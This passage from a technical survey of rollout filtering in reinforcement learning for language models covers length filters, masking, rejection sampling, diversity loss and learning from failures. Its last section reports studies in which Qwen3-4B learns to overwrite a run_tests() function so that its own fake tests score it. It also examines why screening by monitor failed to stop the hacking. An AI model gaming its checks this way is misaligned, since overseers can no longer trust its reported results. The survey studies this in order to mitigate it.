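Some filters select on a property that the reward does not measure well. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) introduces GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization) to shorten a model's reasoning. Ordinary GRPO had raised the average response length of Phi-4-reasoning, their 14-billion-parameter model, from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens within 100 training steps. GFPO samples 16 or 24 responses, keeps up to eight of the shortest, whether right or wrong, and computes the baseline from those.

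Accuracy and length below are averages over five benchmarks. The last column gives the share of GRPO's increase in length that each method avoided.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Increase avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 9,500 | |
| GRPO | 72.1% | 13,000 | 0% |
| Shortest 6 of 8 | 72.7% | 12,900 | 4.8% |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 73.4% | 12,000 | 29.7% |
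| Shortest 4 of 24 | 72.3% | 11,000 | 58.2% |
| Best 8 of 16 by reward per token | 71.7% | 10,200 | 79.5% |

None of the differences in accuracy from GRPO was statistically significant. Keeping the shortest responses slowed the growth in length but did not reverse it. This fits the formula for traits. The filter drops long responses whether they are right or wrong, so the update neither reinforces long correct responses nor penalises long wrong ones. Shrivastava and colleagues note that this version gives no gradient beyond the length of the longest response it keeps, except from the KL penalty.

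Ranking by reward per token keeps some of the long wrong responses, which then receive negative advantages. Both this method and keeping the shortest eight sampled 16 responses and trained on eight, but ranking by reward per token avoided 79.5% of the increase in length, compared with 29.7% for keeping the shortest. It also made training somewhat less stable. The reward in all these runs included a mild length penalty, so the filter was not the only pressure toward shorter responses.

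*rStar2-Agent* filters successes and failures differently. Under ordinary GRPO, about 10% of the tool calls in the model's correct rollouts contained errors late in training, and about 15% did for a 32-billion-parameter model. These rollouts received the full reward because it depended only on the final answer. The developers sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept half of the failures at random. They also kept half of the successes, favouring those with few tool errors and clean formatting, and computed the baseline from the 16 remaining rollouts.

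This creates pressure against tool errors without a penalty in the reward. Suppose half of the successes and half of the failures contain an error. Without a filter, s₊ and s₋ are both 0.5 and there is no pressure. If the filter keeps only clean successes and a random half of the failures, s₊ falls to zero while s₋ stays at 0.5, so the update discourages errors. Filtering the failures in the same way would remove the pressure. In the experiments, the error rate with the filter kept falling after the rate under GRPO had levelled off.

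*rStar2-Agent* prefers this filter to an explicit penalty, which it expects to need careful tuning and to discourage exploration early in training. But a filter can misjudge rollouts too. Reasoning scores fell when the filter was changed to also favour correct rollouts without repeated phrases. The repetition detector had flagged rollouts in which the model ran similar code on different inputs to check its answer.

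### Masking over-long responses

Reinforcement learning systems cut off responses at a maximum length and usually treat the truncated ones as wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that this can penalise sound reasoning for being long. When they masked truncated responses, training became more stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a soft length penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

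kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post, argues that developers should never mask in this way. Masking a response applies no pressure against it, so the policy has no reason to avoid the behaviour. It also makes training differ from deployment, where nobody removes the over-long responses before users see them. Hard problems tend to need long reasoning, so the mask may affect them most. kalomaze recommends keeping truncated responses as failures, using the soft penalty alone, or first fine-tuning the model on short responses.

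When developers remove the over-long responses before computing the baseline, masking puts no pressure at all on the model to finish. The average update raises the success rate only among responses that do finish. A policy that finishes one response in ten and is always right when it does would have a perfect score by this measure, but a user with the same length limit would get an answer only 10% of the time.

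According to kalomaze, DAPO computes advantages before masking truncated responses. The post criticises this order as a second source of bias, since the masked responses still affect the baseline. But the bias is useful here, because the truncated failures lower the baseline and so raise the advantages of the responses that finish, which keeps a weak pressure against over-long responses. Computing the baseline from the finished responses alone would be more consistent but would remove that pressure.

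Whether masking makes training less like deployment depends on the length limits. If the limit is the same in both, a truncated response is a real failure that the model should learn to avoid. If deployment allows much longer responses, some of the truncated responses would have reached a correct answer, and penalising them teaches the model to stop too early. *rStar2-Agent*, for example, used limits of 8,000 and then 12,000 tokens in training but allowed up to 30,000 in mathematics tests.

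Yet masking brought no benefit even there, and the share of over-long rollouts rose. The developers suspect that many of these rollouts were stuck in repetition, which a higher limit would not have fixed. They went back to giving truncated responses a negative reward, and whenever the share of over-long responses jumped after that, it soon fell again. Similarly, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that correcting for truncated responses in the first stage of training did not improve results at long context lengths such as 32,000 tokens.

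The gain that Yu and colleagues measured is also weaker evidence for masking than it seems, because they compared masking with a full penalty for truncated responses in an early version of their system, before they had introduced the soft penalty. The result suggests that masking can be better than a full penalty, but not that it is better than a soft one. kalomaze quotes the documentation of verl, the software library they used, according to which most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without the mask.

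Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, provides the most disputed evidence. The project's plan in Hugging Face's *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* listed the mask and the soft penalty as separate experiments. In later project reports that kalomaze quotes, the team called the mask essential to stability, especially with several updates per batch. This is plausible because negative weights on old samples can push probabilities down without limit, and masking truncated failures removes some of the longest negatively weighted responses.

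The team then found that rewards rose while scores on separate tests fell. It suspected a mismatch between training and test problems, and later reported that the collapse went away when it raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze suspects that masking caused the collapse and notes that one of the runs with 128 prompts also seemed to be heading for one, but concedes that too many other factors could explain the results. A bias from masking should not disappear with a larger batch, since masking still removes the same kinds of responses. The recovery therefore suggests that the cause was noise, which masking can make worse by leaving fewer responses in each update.

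kalomaze's case is strongest when training and deployment share a length limit and most truncated responses are repetitive. Masking is easier to defend when the training limit is artificially low and many truncated responses would have succeeded with more room. Developers can find out by letting a sample of the truncated responses continue and counting how many reach the right answer.

### Rejecting samples from a mismatched policy

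The filters so far select responses by content or score. Others reject samples that the current policy would be unlikely to produce. Such samples are common when generation and training run at the same time, or when developers use a smaller or compressed model to generate responses with less compute. The staleness rule in *GLM-5* filters them by age, while newer methods compare probabilities directly.

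Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Jackpot*, apply rejection sampling to individual tokens. Let q be a token's probability under the model that generated it and p its probability under the policy that the developers want to train on. Jackpot accepts the token with probability

min(1, p / (λq))

and masks it otherwise. Classical rejection sampling would set λ to the highest ratio of p to q over the whole vocabulary. With more than 100,000 possible tokens, that ratio can be so large that almost nothing passes. Chen and colleagues use λ = 1, which accepts far more tokens but matches the target only approximately. They prove that, for any given acceptance rate, this kind of rule brings the accepted tokens as close as possible to the target in KL divergence.

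Suppose the generating model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the target gives each 50%. Jackpot accepts the first token 62.5% of the time and the second always, so it keeps 70% of the samples. The accepted tokens split 71% to 29%, which is closer to the target. The target's KL divergence from the sampled distribution is 0.22 nats before rejection and 0.10 after. Jackpot then reweights the accepted tokens to correct more of the difference, and caps the weights to keep training stable.

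Chen and colleagues tested Jackpot under extreme mismatch. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated all the rollouts for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed without a correction, but Jackpot kept it stable for much longer and nearly matched training on the larger model's own rollouts. In another experiment, they generated enough rollouts at once for up to 128 updates, which more than doubled the speed of training. Jackpot improved results by 8% on AIME and 20% on AMC, another American mathematics competition, compared with uncorrected training.

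*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard decision to keep or drop a sample with a smooth one. Because the importance weight r can become very large, its method, Rejection-Gated Policy Optimization, passes r through a function g that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The method then weights each sample's gradient by r times the slope of g, instead of by r alone. The slope is steepest near r = 1, where the old and new policies agree. At one plausible setting, a sample that has become twice as likely gets about 5% of the weight of an unchanged one, and a sample that has become a fifth as likely gets about 1%.

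This limits the noise from stale samples but adds some bias. In a small test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, Sun and colleagues reported 14.8% more reward than PPO and 16% less KL divergence from the original model.

Filtering rollouts for quality deliberately moves the training data away from what the current policy would produce, while filtering for mismatch moves the data back towards it, including the policy's mistakes. A rollout can pass one filter and fail the other, since a stale rollout may be correct and a fresh one wrong. If developers train a larger model on a smaller model's rollouts and filter only for correctness, the training data follows the smaller model's distribution of correct answers. Rejecting mismatched tokens brings that distribution closer to the larger model's, but it cannot add solutions that the smaller model never writes.

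## What does a model lose when it never trains on its failures?

Models trained only on their successes often lose some of their ways of solving a problem, even though in theory a correctness filter should not make correct answers less varied, because it keeps the relative odds of all correct responses. These models also never learn from their failed attempts, which can contain many sound steps.

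### How correct methods disappear

Small samples are one reason a model can lose correct methods during filtering. Suppose a policy uses two correct methods equally often, and four correct responses survive each round. If the model fits the survivors exactly, there is a 12.5% chance that one method vanishes in the first round, and later rounds cannot bring it back. Biologists call the same process genetic drift. With m survivors per round, the chance that two random correct responses use different methods is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/m each round. That chance starts at 50%, and after ten rounds it is 2.8% with four survivors per round and 39% with 40. Real training narrows the model more slowly, because one round moves it only part of the way toward the survivors and other prompts may teach the missing method.

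*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates a policy that chooses among 300 possible responses. At the start, two equally likely sets of 20 correct responses together made up about 96% of the policy's output. The simulation trained the policy with GRPO-style updates on groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples. Both sets earned the same reward, but their probabilities drifted apart, generally further when the sample groups were smaller.

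They then ran 900 trials, some with one correct group smaller than the other. In 92.4% of them, one group fell below an average of one example per batch of samples within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those trials recovered in the next 200 steps. GRPO also trains on failures, so drift is not unique to filtering.

A policy can narrow even without bad luck in sampling. Suppose it gives one correct response a probability of 30%, another correct response 10%, and a wrong response 60%. If developers filter a large sample once and train until the model fits the survivors, the two correct responses end up at 75% and 25%, still three to one. The result is different if they take many tiny steps, each on fresh survivors. In a model that stores a separate score for each response, an average step raises each correct response's score in proportion to its probability, so the common response at first gains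 three times as much as the rare one. By the time the policy succeeds 99% of the time, the common response is 24 times as likely as the rare one. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the success rate, which depends only on the combined probability of the correct responses, so the training objective does not preserve the ratio between them.

How often developers refresh the samples therefore matters. In a single round of filtering and fitting, the model is trained to match a fixed distribution that includes the rare method. If developers draw a new sample for every step, the same filter becomes reinforcement learning, and the model is no longer trained to match the original proportions.

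One control experiment by Li and colleagues fits this account. They sampled 128 responses per problem from a model with half a billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on a varied selection of the correct ones. Averaged over six mathematical benchmarks, accuracy on one attempt rose from 20.9% to 22.2%, while the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell only from 44.2% to 43.5%. That chance might have fallen further if they had filtered for correctness alone, without selecting for variety.

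Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR) combines GRPO with stored responses. It trains on a stored response only when the response has become less likely than under the original model. TAR scored 24.9% with one attempt and 46.9% with eight, compared with 24.8% and 45.4% for GRPO alone.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When a model cannot match the filtered distribution p exactly, its errors depend partly on which direction of the KL divergence training minimises. Fine-tuning on the samples that pass the filter minimises the forward divergence, D(p‖π_θ). Kruszewski and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, D(π_θ‖p_β), where p_β is the target of the soft filter described earlier.

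The forward divergence splits into two costs:

D(p‖π_θ) = −ln Z_θ + D(p‖π_θ⁺)

Here Z_θ is the trained model's success rate, and π_θ⁺ is the trained model restricted to its correct responses. The first term is the divergence due to failures, and the second is the divergence due to getting the mix of correct responses wrong. In the earlier example of a policy that passes 90% of the time but rarely gives one of two correct responses, the failures contribute 0.105 nats and the uneven mix contributes 0.46.

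The reverse divergence from p is infinite for any model that can fail. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore study a family of divergences with a parameter α. The divergence is the forward one at α = 0 and approaches the reverse one as α approaches 1. When α is close to 1, the penalty for failing dominates, so minimising the divergence is nearly the same as maximising the success rate.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the difference in a toy model whose choice of each token depends only on the previous one, which makes it too simple to match the target distribution. With β = 0.02, reinforcement learning produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but its entropy averaged only 0.23 nats and its forward divergence from the target was 5.86. The lowest forward divergence possible for this kind of model was 0.95, but only 43% of the outputs were valid at that point. A large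 language model can fit its target much better, so its trade-off between validity and divergence should be milder.

Reinforcement learning uses the reverse divergence partly for convenience. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that developers can estimate it from the current policy's own samples, while the forward divergence requires samples from the target. A filter can supply those target samples if enough rollouts pass.

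Kruszewski and colleagues tested the trade-off on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. Their method, α-DPG, samples responses from the current policy and compares each correct response's probability with its target probability. At α = 0, a correct response gets a weight of +1 if it has half its target probability and −0.5 if it has twice its target probability. Every failure gets −1. The method then subtracts an average, as other reinforcement learning algorithms do. As α approaches 1, all correct responses get nearly the same weight.

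The last column below measures the variety of lemmas that each model used in its attempted proofs.

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Lemma entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 (forward) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
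| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 (nearly reverse) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO made the prover more reliable, but the GRPO model solved 11 fewer test problems than the original within 256 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. With α = 0.25, the prover solved four more problems than the original, a small difference on a test of 200.

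Researchers can therefore choose a balance between precision and coverage by changing the divergence. These results do not show that a plain filter would do the same, because the comparison did not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and even at α = 0 the method draws fresh samples and trains on failures. The evidence also comes from only one model and one task.

Forward KL divergence is not always better than reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two as penalties for drifting from the original model, and the reverse penalty worked better on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

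A forward penalty also does little to preserve strategies that earn less reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy can still take over if its reward advantage is large compared with β. Suppose the best strategy starts with a 20% share and succeeds 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50%. With β = 0.005, the best strategy's share rises to at least 95%.

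### Training on only correct or only wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of training on successes and on failures. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, sampling eight responses to each. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct responses, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. The researchers then sampled 256 responses to each test problem.

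| Method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

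Training on correct responses alone raised accuracy on the first attempt but reduced what the model could solve with many attempts. On MATH, the trained model was already behind the original at four attempts. Training on wrong responses alone raised first-attempt accuracy by nearly as much and did not reduce what the model could solve with 256 attempts. The AIME differences are less certain, because the drop from 46.7% to 43.3% is a single problem.

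Comparing only first attempts would miss most of this. For example, Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO, but they measured average accuracy, not coverage.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by looking at individual tokens. Suppose the model chooses among three next tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A and B can both lead to a correct answer, while C leads to a wrong one. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit. Under the loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse, one update changes the logits by the following amounts, multiplied by the learning rate.

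| Sampled token | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a correct response | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| C, in a wrong response | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.16 |

Suppose tokens A and B would both work as the next token, and C is wrong. Rewarding A lowers the probability of B, and lowers it more than that of C. Penalising C raises A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, so the effect of a penalty depends on which tokens the model already rates as likely. Penalising a wrong answer also has little effect on tokens whose probability is already close to one, such as those in ordinary grammar, because the change shrinks as a token's probability approaches one.

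This explanation is incomplete because it describes single samples. The two kinds of update differ only in their baseline, so they should point in the same direction when averaged over unlimited fresh samples. The difference in results must come from finite samples, repeated steps on the same batch, and details such as how the loss treats long responses.

Problems that the model has already mastered probably account for much of the lost diversity. When every response to a prompt is correct, training on wrong responses doesn't change the model, because there are none. Training on correct responses still raises the probability of whichever ones the model happened to sample, and over many updates the model gradually stops producing the others. As the model improves, this happens on more and more prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy fell quickly when they trained on correct responses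 and stayed close to its original level when they trained on wrong ones.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer either directly or after reasoning at length. The researchers trained it in the direct mode, where it performs worse. GRPO and training on wrong responses both brought it close to the accuracy of its reasoning mode, at about 94% on MATH. Training on correct responses did not improve it, and coverage on MATH and AMC fell. They argue that training on correct responses reinforced the model's already most common way of answering and suppressed the better one.

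Both were Qwen models with strong mathematical training, which matters because the method relies on the model's existing preferences. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three base models, using DAPO, which trains on both kinds of response, as the reference.

- On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind alone improved the training reward, but both together did better. Training on wrong responses only matched DAPO's pass@32 and did not exceed it.
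- On a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, either kind alone damaged performance. Only the combination improved it steadily.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on correct responses first lowered the reward and then raised it again, as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning step by step. Training on wrong responses made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

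A penalty takes probability away from the sampled tokens and spreads it over all the others. This preserves alternatives, but it also leads to the garbled text, because irrelevant tokens gain probability too. These small gains can accumulate if no update ever rewards a good response. The guessing shows a weakness of training on correct responses, since a lucky guess also passes the filter.

Tang and colleagues conclude that training only on wrong responses works only for certain models. They do not dispute that training only on correct responses narrows the policy, and in their experiments it also lowered entropy quickly and made responses shorter. When they varied the weights on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving successes half the weight of failures worked best on validation problems. Zhu and colleagues gave successes a tenth of the weight of failures. The best ratio probably depends on the model,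 but both studies got good results by keeping the successes and giving them less weight than the failures.

### Why entropy is a poor measure of useful variety

High entropy can mean that a model knows many solutions, or that it makes many different mistakes. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that the second meaning usually dominates, because there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. They propose effective entropy, which counts only correct responses:

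H_eff = −Σ f(y) π(y | x) ln π(y | x)

A policy that always answers correctly and uses two responses equally often has an ordinary entropy of 0.69 nats. A second policy gives one correct response half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,000 wrong ones. Its ordinary entropy is 4.15 nats, six times as high, even though it has only one correct response. The effective entropies of the two policies are 0.69 and 0.35 nats, respectively.

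Removing a large variety of wrong answers lowers entropy, so a fall in entropy during filtering does not by itself mean the model has lost anything useful. Some of the evidence above is ambiguous for the same reason. High entropy from training on wrong responses could reflect useful alternatives or the start of garbled text. In the Lean experiment, the measure of lemma variety included failed proofs as well as successful ones. The number of problems solved in 256 attempts is better evidence, although it also rises when a model simply becomes more accurate.

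Fu and colleagues compared GRPO with versions that added a reward for either ordinary or effective entropy. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 48.4% with one attempt and 70.1% with 32 attempts over six benchmarks. Rewarding ordinary entropy gave 48.7% and 69.5%, so it did not improve coverage. Rewarding effective entropy gave 50.6% and 71.6%.

Effective entropy is also flawed, because it can rise when the model succeeds more often without finding any new method, so the researchers counted strategies directly as well. They took 441 problems that both 7-billion-parameter models had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, drew eight correct solutions per problem from each model, and grouped the solutions by their reasoning. They set the grouping threshold using pairs of solutions that two mathematicians had labelled as the same or different strategies. The GRPO model used an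 average of 2.31 strategies per problem, and the model trained with effective entropy used 2.68. Higher accuracy cannot explain the difference, because both models contributed the same number of correct solutions. But the difference is modest, and the test leaves out the hardest problems, where a rare method might matter most.

### What failed attempts contain

A wrong final answer can follow pages of sound reasoning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,000 long responses from an open DeepSeek-R1 dataset. They trained one copy only on correct responses and another only on wrong responses to the same prompts. Both used the ordinary next-token loss, so the second copy learned to imitate the failures.

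| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model without this training | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Correct answers only | 52.8% | 39.4% |
| Wrong answers only | 41.7% | 34.0% |

Imitating wrong answers produced about three quarters of the gain on both tests. The failed responses came from a much stronger reasoner and contained habits the student model lacked, such as checking a result, noticing an error and trying another approach. A model that imitates its own failures already has whatever habits they contain, so these figures don't imply that it would gain as much.

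In the same study, training only on successes made one model worse. Yang and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from a large set of DeepSeek-R1's responses, sampled 32 answers from it to each of about 2,000 questions, and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 7.5 points. They suspect that the model had seen many of the questions in its earlier training. Methods that also used the wrong answers all did better than fine-tuning on the correct answers alone.

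One paper's method divides each failed response into steps and has two judge models label them. A step counts as sound only if both judges agree that it is, and steps that correct an earlier mistake can also count. The method then reduces or reverses the penalty on sound steps, so that training encourages a good step even when the final answer is wrong. It gave the best results of the methods in the paper's comparison.

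Failures also differ in how much a model learns from them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another copy on wrong answers. To answer a new question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came when the number of wrong examples increased from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points.

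Plausible wrong answers helped most. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" is a more useful negative example than a phrase from another question. Leaving out these near misses directly hurts the model, because training on correct answers hardly lowered their probability. But even unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%, so part of the gain may come from comparing two models, whatever the second one learned. Hamdan and Yuret say their two-part model cannot easily generate text, so they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

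Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, found a similar pattern in written reasoning. They trained a separate model to produce well-structured solutions with wrong answers, then paired these with correct solutions from the model they wanted to improve. Training on these pairs with DPO, after standard reinforcement learning, raised the average scores of all three models they tried. Pairs that used ordinary failed samples did not do so consistently. A filter that discards all failures therefore removes near misses that the model could learn a lot from, along with samples whose obvious faults it has already learned to avoid.

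### Removing the bad steps and keeping the run

For agents, developers can keep a whole run and leave only the bad steps out of the loss, as the *GLM-5* developers did:

L = −Σₜ wₜ ln π(aₜ | everything before step t)

The weight wₜ is 1 for a step the model should imitate and 0 for a mistake, but the mistake stays in the context for later steps.

The simplest masking methods use error messages to identify bad turns. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sampled runs from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept the 6,548 whose final code passed its tests, and masked every turn that had triggered a formatting error. Training on the remaining turns raised the model's success rate on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified from about 11% to about 20%. This gain combines the effects of filtering and masking.

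*SWE-Lego* (2026) measures the effect of masking on its own and reports an improvement of more than two points. Its masking rule exempts errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs a test file, because a good engineer would often expect an error message there.

When a program goes wrong without an error message, identifying the harmful steps takes judgement. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step of 5,000 failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it whether the run had succeeded. They masked the harmful steps, about 7% of the total, and trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on the remaining steps and 5,000 successful runs. The runs came from other, stronger models. Each figure below averages seven evaluations on SWE-bench Verified.

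| Training data | Bugs fixed | Fixed at least once in 7 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successful and failed runs, no masking | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successful runs, and failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both kinds of run with harmful steps masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Adding failed runs without masking lowered the score by 2.4 points, so discarding them was better than imitating them whole. Adding them with masking raised the score by 1.3 points over the filter. That gain is small, since training the same model with a different random seed can change the score by about 1.1 points. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only failed runs, with three training runs without masking and two with it. Masking raised the average from 28.5% to 29.7%. In the main comparison, masking did not increase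 the share of bugs fixed at least once in seven attempts, which was 45.8% with both methods.

The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps labeled by humans, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. This may explain the last row of the table. In a failed run, masking some sound steps by mistake does little harm compared with the benefit of masking errors. A successful run has fewer errors to mask, so the filter can do more harm than good. A step filter that helps on failed runs may therefore not help everywhere.

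Slinko and colleagues say that masking lets the model learn to recover from errors. Their results are consistent with this, but they measured how many bugs were fixed and did not test recovery separately. In a failed run, the agent may never have recovered, and the steps after a mistake may build on that mistake.

### When discarding is the better choice

Penalizing failures relies on labeling them correctly. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, perhaps because they use an unexpected format. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, 9% of all responses are correct answers that the verifier rejects, and 10% are real failures. Nearly half of the negative examples are therefore correct. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, only about 1% of the negative examples are correct. Failure labels are thus least reliable on problems the model usually solves,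 which is also where GRPO gives each failure its largest negative weight.

Discarding failures does not fully avoid this problem, because a correct method that the verifier always rejects also disappears from the filtered data. But filtering only leaves a wrongly rejected response out of the loss, while penalizing it each time the sample is reused can keep lowering its probability. Developers who train for many steps on a stored batch, or on another model's responses, therefore have good reason to discard failures unless they clip or cap the negative weights.

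A run that ended because a server crashed contains no evidence against the agent's actions, so penalising it only adds noise. If the starting model is weak, most of its failures may be so obviously bad that lowering their probability teaches it little about the right answer. Correct examples, ideally from a stronger model, are more useful then. A filter is also enough when users will see only one response and the developers plan only one or two rounds, which leaves little time for drift. Developers can limit drift further by sampling many responses per prompt and restarting from the original model each round, as Singh and colleagues did with ReST-EM.

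The case for keeping failures is strongest when the verifier is reliable, the samples are fresh, and someone will draw many responses from the finished model. Proof search is one example, because a computer can check every attempt and a single success is enough. Another is a model that will undergo more reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only methods the model still sometimes uses.

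## Does removing bad behaviour from the data remove it from the model?

Some rollouts that developers want to discard have high rewards. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring, so a filter based on reward keeps these rollouts and training reinforces them. Developers can add a monitor that flags suspected hacks, then either drop the flagged rollouts from the update (*screening*) or keep them and lower their reward (a *penalty*).

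In the most careful test so far, hacking sometimes became the model's dominant behaviour even when the screen caught every hack. This is surprising because a hack that never enters the update cannot be reinforced.

### A coding environment with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response receives a reward of 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the unit tests. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the response defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one, and the environment scores the response with whatever tests the model wrote.

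The prompt doesn't mention this loophole, and a hack earns no more than an honest correct answer. But the model solves only about 20% of the training problems at the start, so hacking is a much easier way to earn the full reward. Without intervention, the model learned to hack in every run on these problems.

The researchers call a response a hack only if it passes its own tests and fails the real ones. This gives five types of response, shown here with their rewards when the code compiles and the monitor's labels are perfect.

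| Type of response | Overwrites the tests? | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correct, with an attempted hack | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hack | Yes | 3.5 | 0.5 | Dropped |
| Failed hack | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The standard penalty is 3.0, the same as the reward for correctness. A detected hack therefore earns exactly what an honest wrong answer earns.

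Training used GRPO with 16 responses to each prompt. A screened-out rollout does not count towards its group's average reward or standard deviation, and it contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The KL penalty still applies to its tokens, which keeps the total KL loss comparable with runs without screening.

### Three runs, then ten

The same researchers published a first version of the experiment in December 2025, with three runs of 200 steps for each method. They tested the trained models on new problems that still had the loophole. Models trained without intervention hacked in 79% of their responses. In another 14%, they answered correctly but also overwrote the tests.

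With perfect labels, both remedies seemed to work. The hacking rate was about 0% after training with a penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained in an environment without the loophole. In the screening runs, however, attempts to overwrite the tests kept increasing, and the number of full hacks rose slowly even though screening removed all of them from the updates.

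*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, also reported that the best interventions matched training without a loophole, but that results varied from run to run.

The November 2026 study used ten runs per method and trained for 400 steps. It counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct answers during training, or if the model's accuracy collapsed. With perfect labels and screening, four of the ten runs were hacked.

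This does not contradict the earlier result. If each run has a 40% chance of breaking out, three runs will all stay clean about one time in five. The earlier runs also stopped after half as many steps, so a slow rise in attempted hacks had less time to turn into a breakout.

### Why hacking survived perfect labels

The screen removed every response that met the definition of a hack, but it kept failed hacks and correct answers that also overwrote the tests. In an example run that Wong and colleagues examined, these two types came to make up most of the remaining responses, and training promoted both.

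Training reinforces the correct answers because they earn the full 3.5. Every part of such a response becomes more likely, including any code that overwrites the tests. A failed hack earns only 0.5, which is above average only if other responses in its group do not compile. But when no kept response in the group is correct, training does not penalise a failed hack. Failed hacks also contain much the same code as the correct answers that overwrite the tests, so reinforcing those answers probably makes failed hacks more likely too.

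The earlier formula for traits, m σ (s₊ − s₋), shows that screening can itself favour overwriting the tests. Suppose a policy writes 100 responses, 20 of them correct, and overwrites the tests in a tenth of both the correct and the wrong responses, which makes two correct and eight wrong. Of those eight, six pass their own tests and two fail. If GRPO treats the 100 responses as one group, the pressure is as follows.

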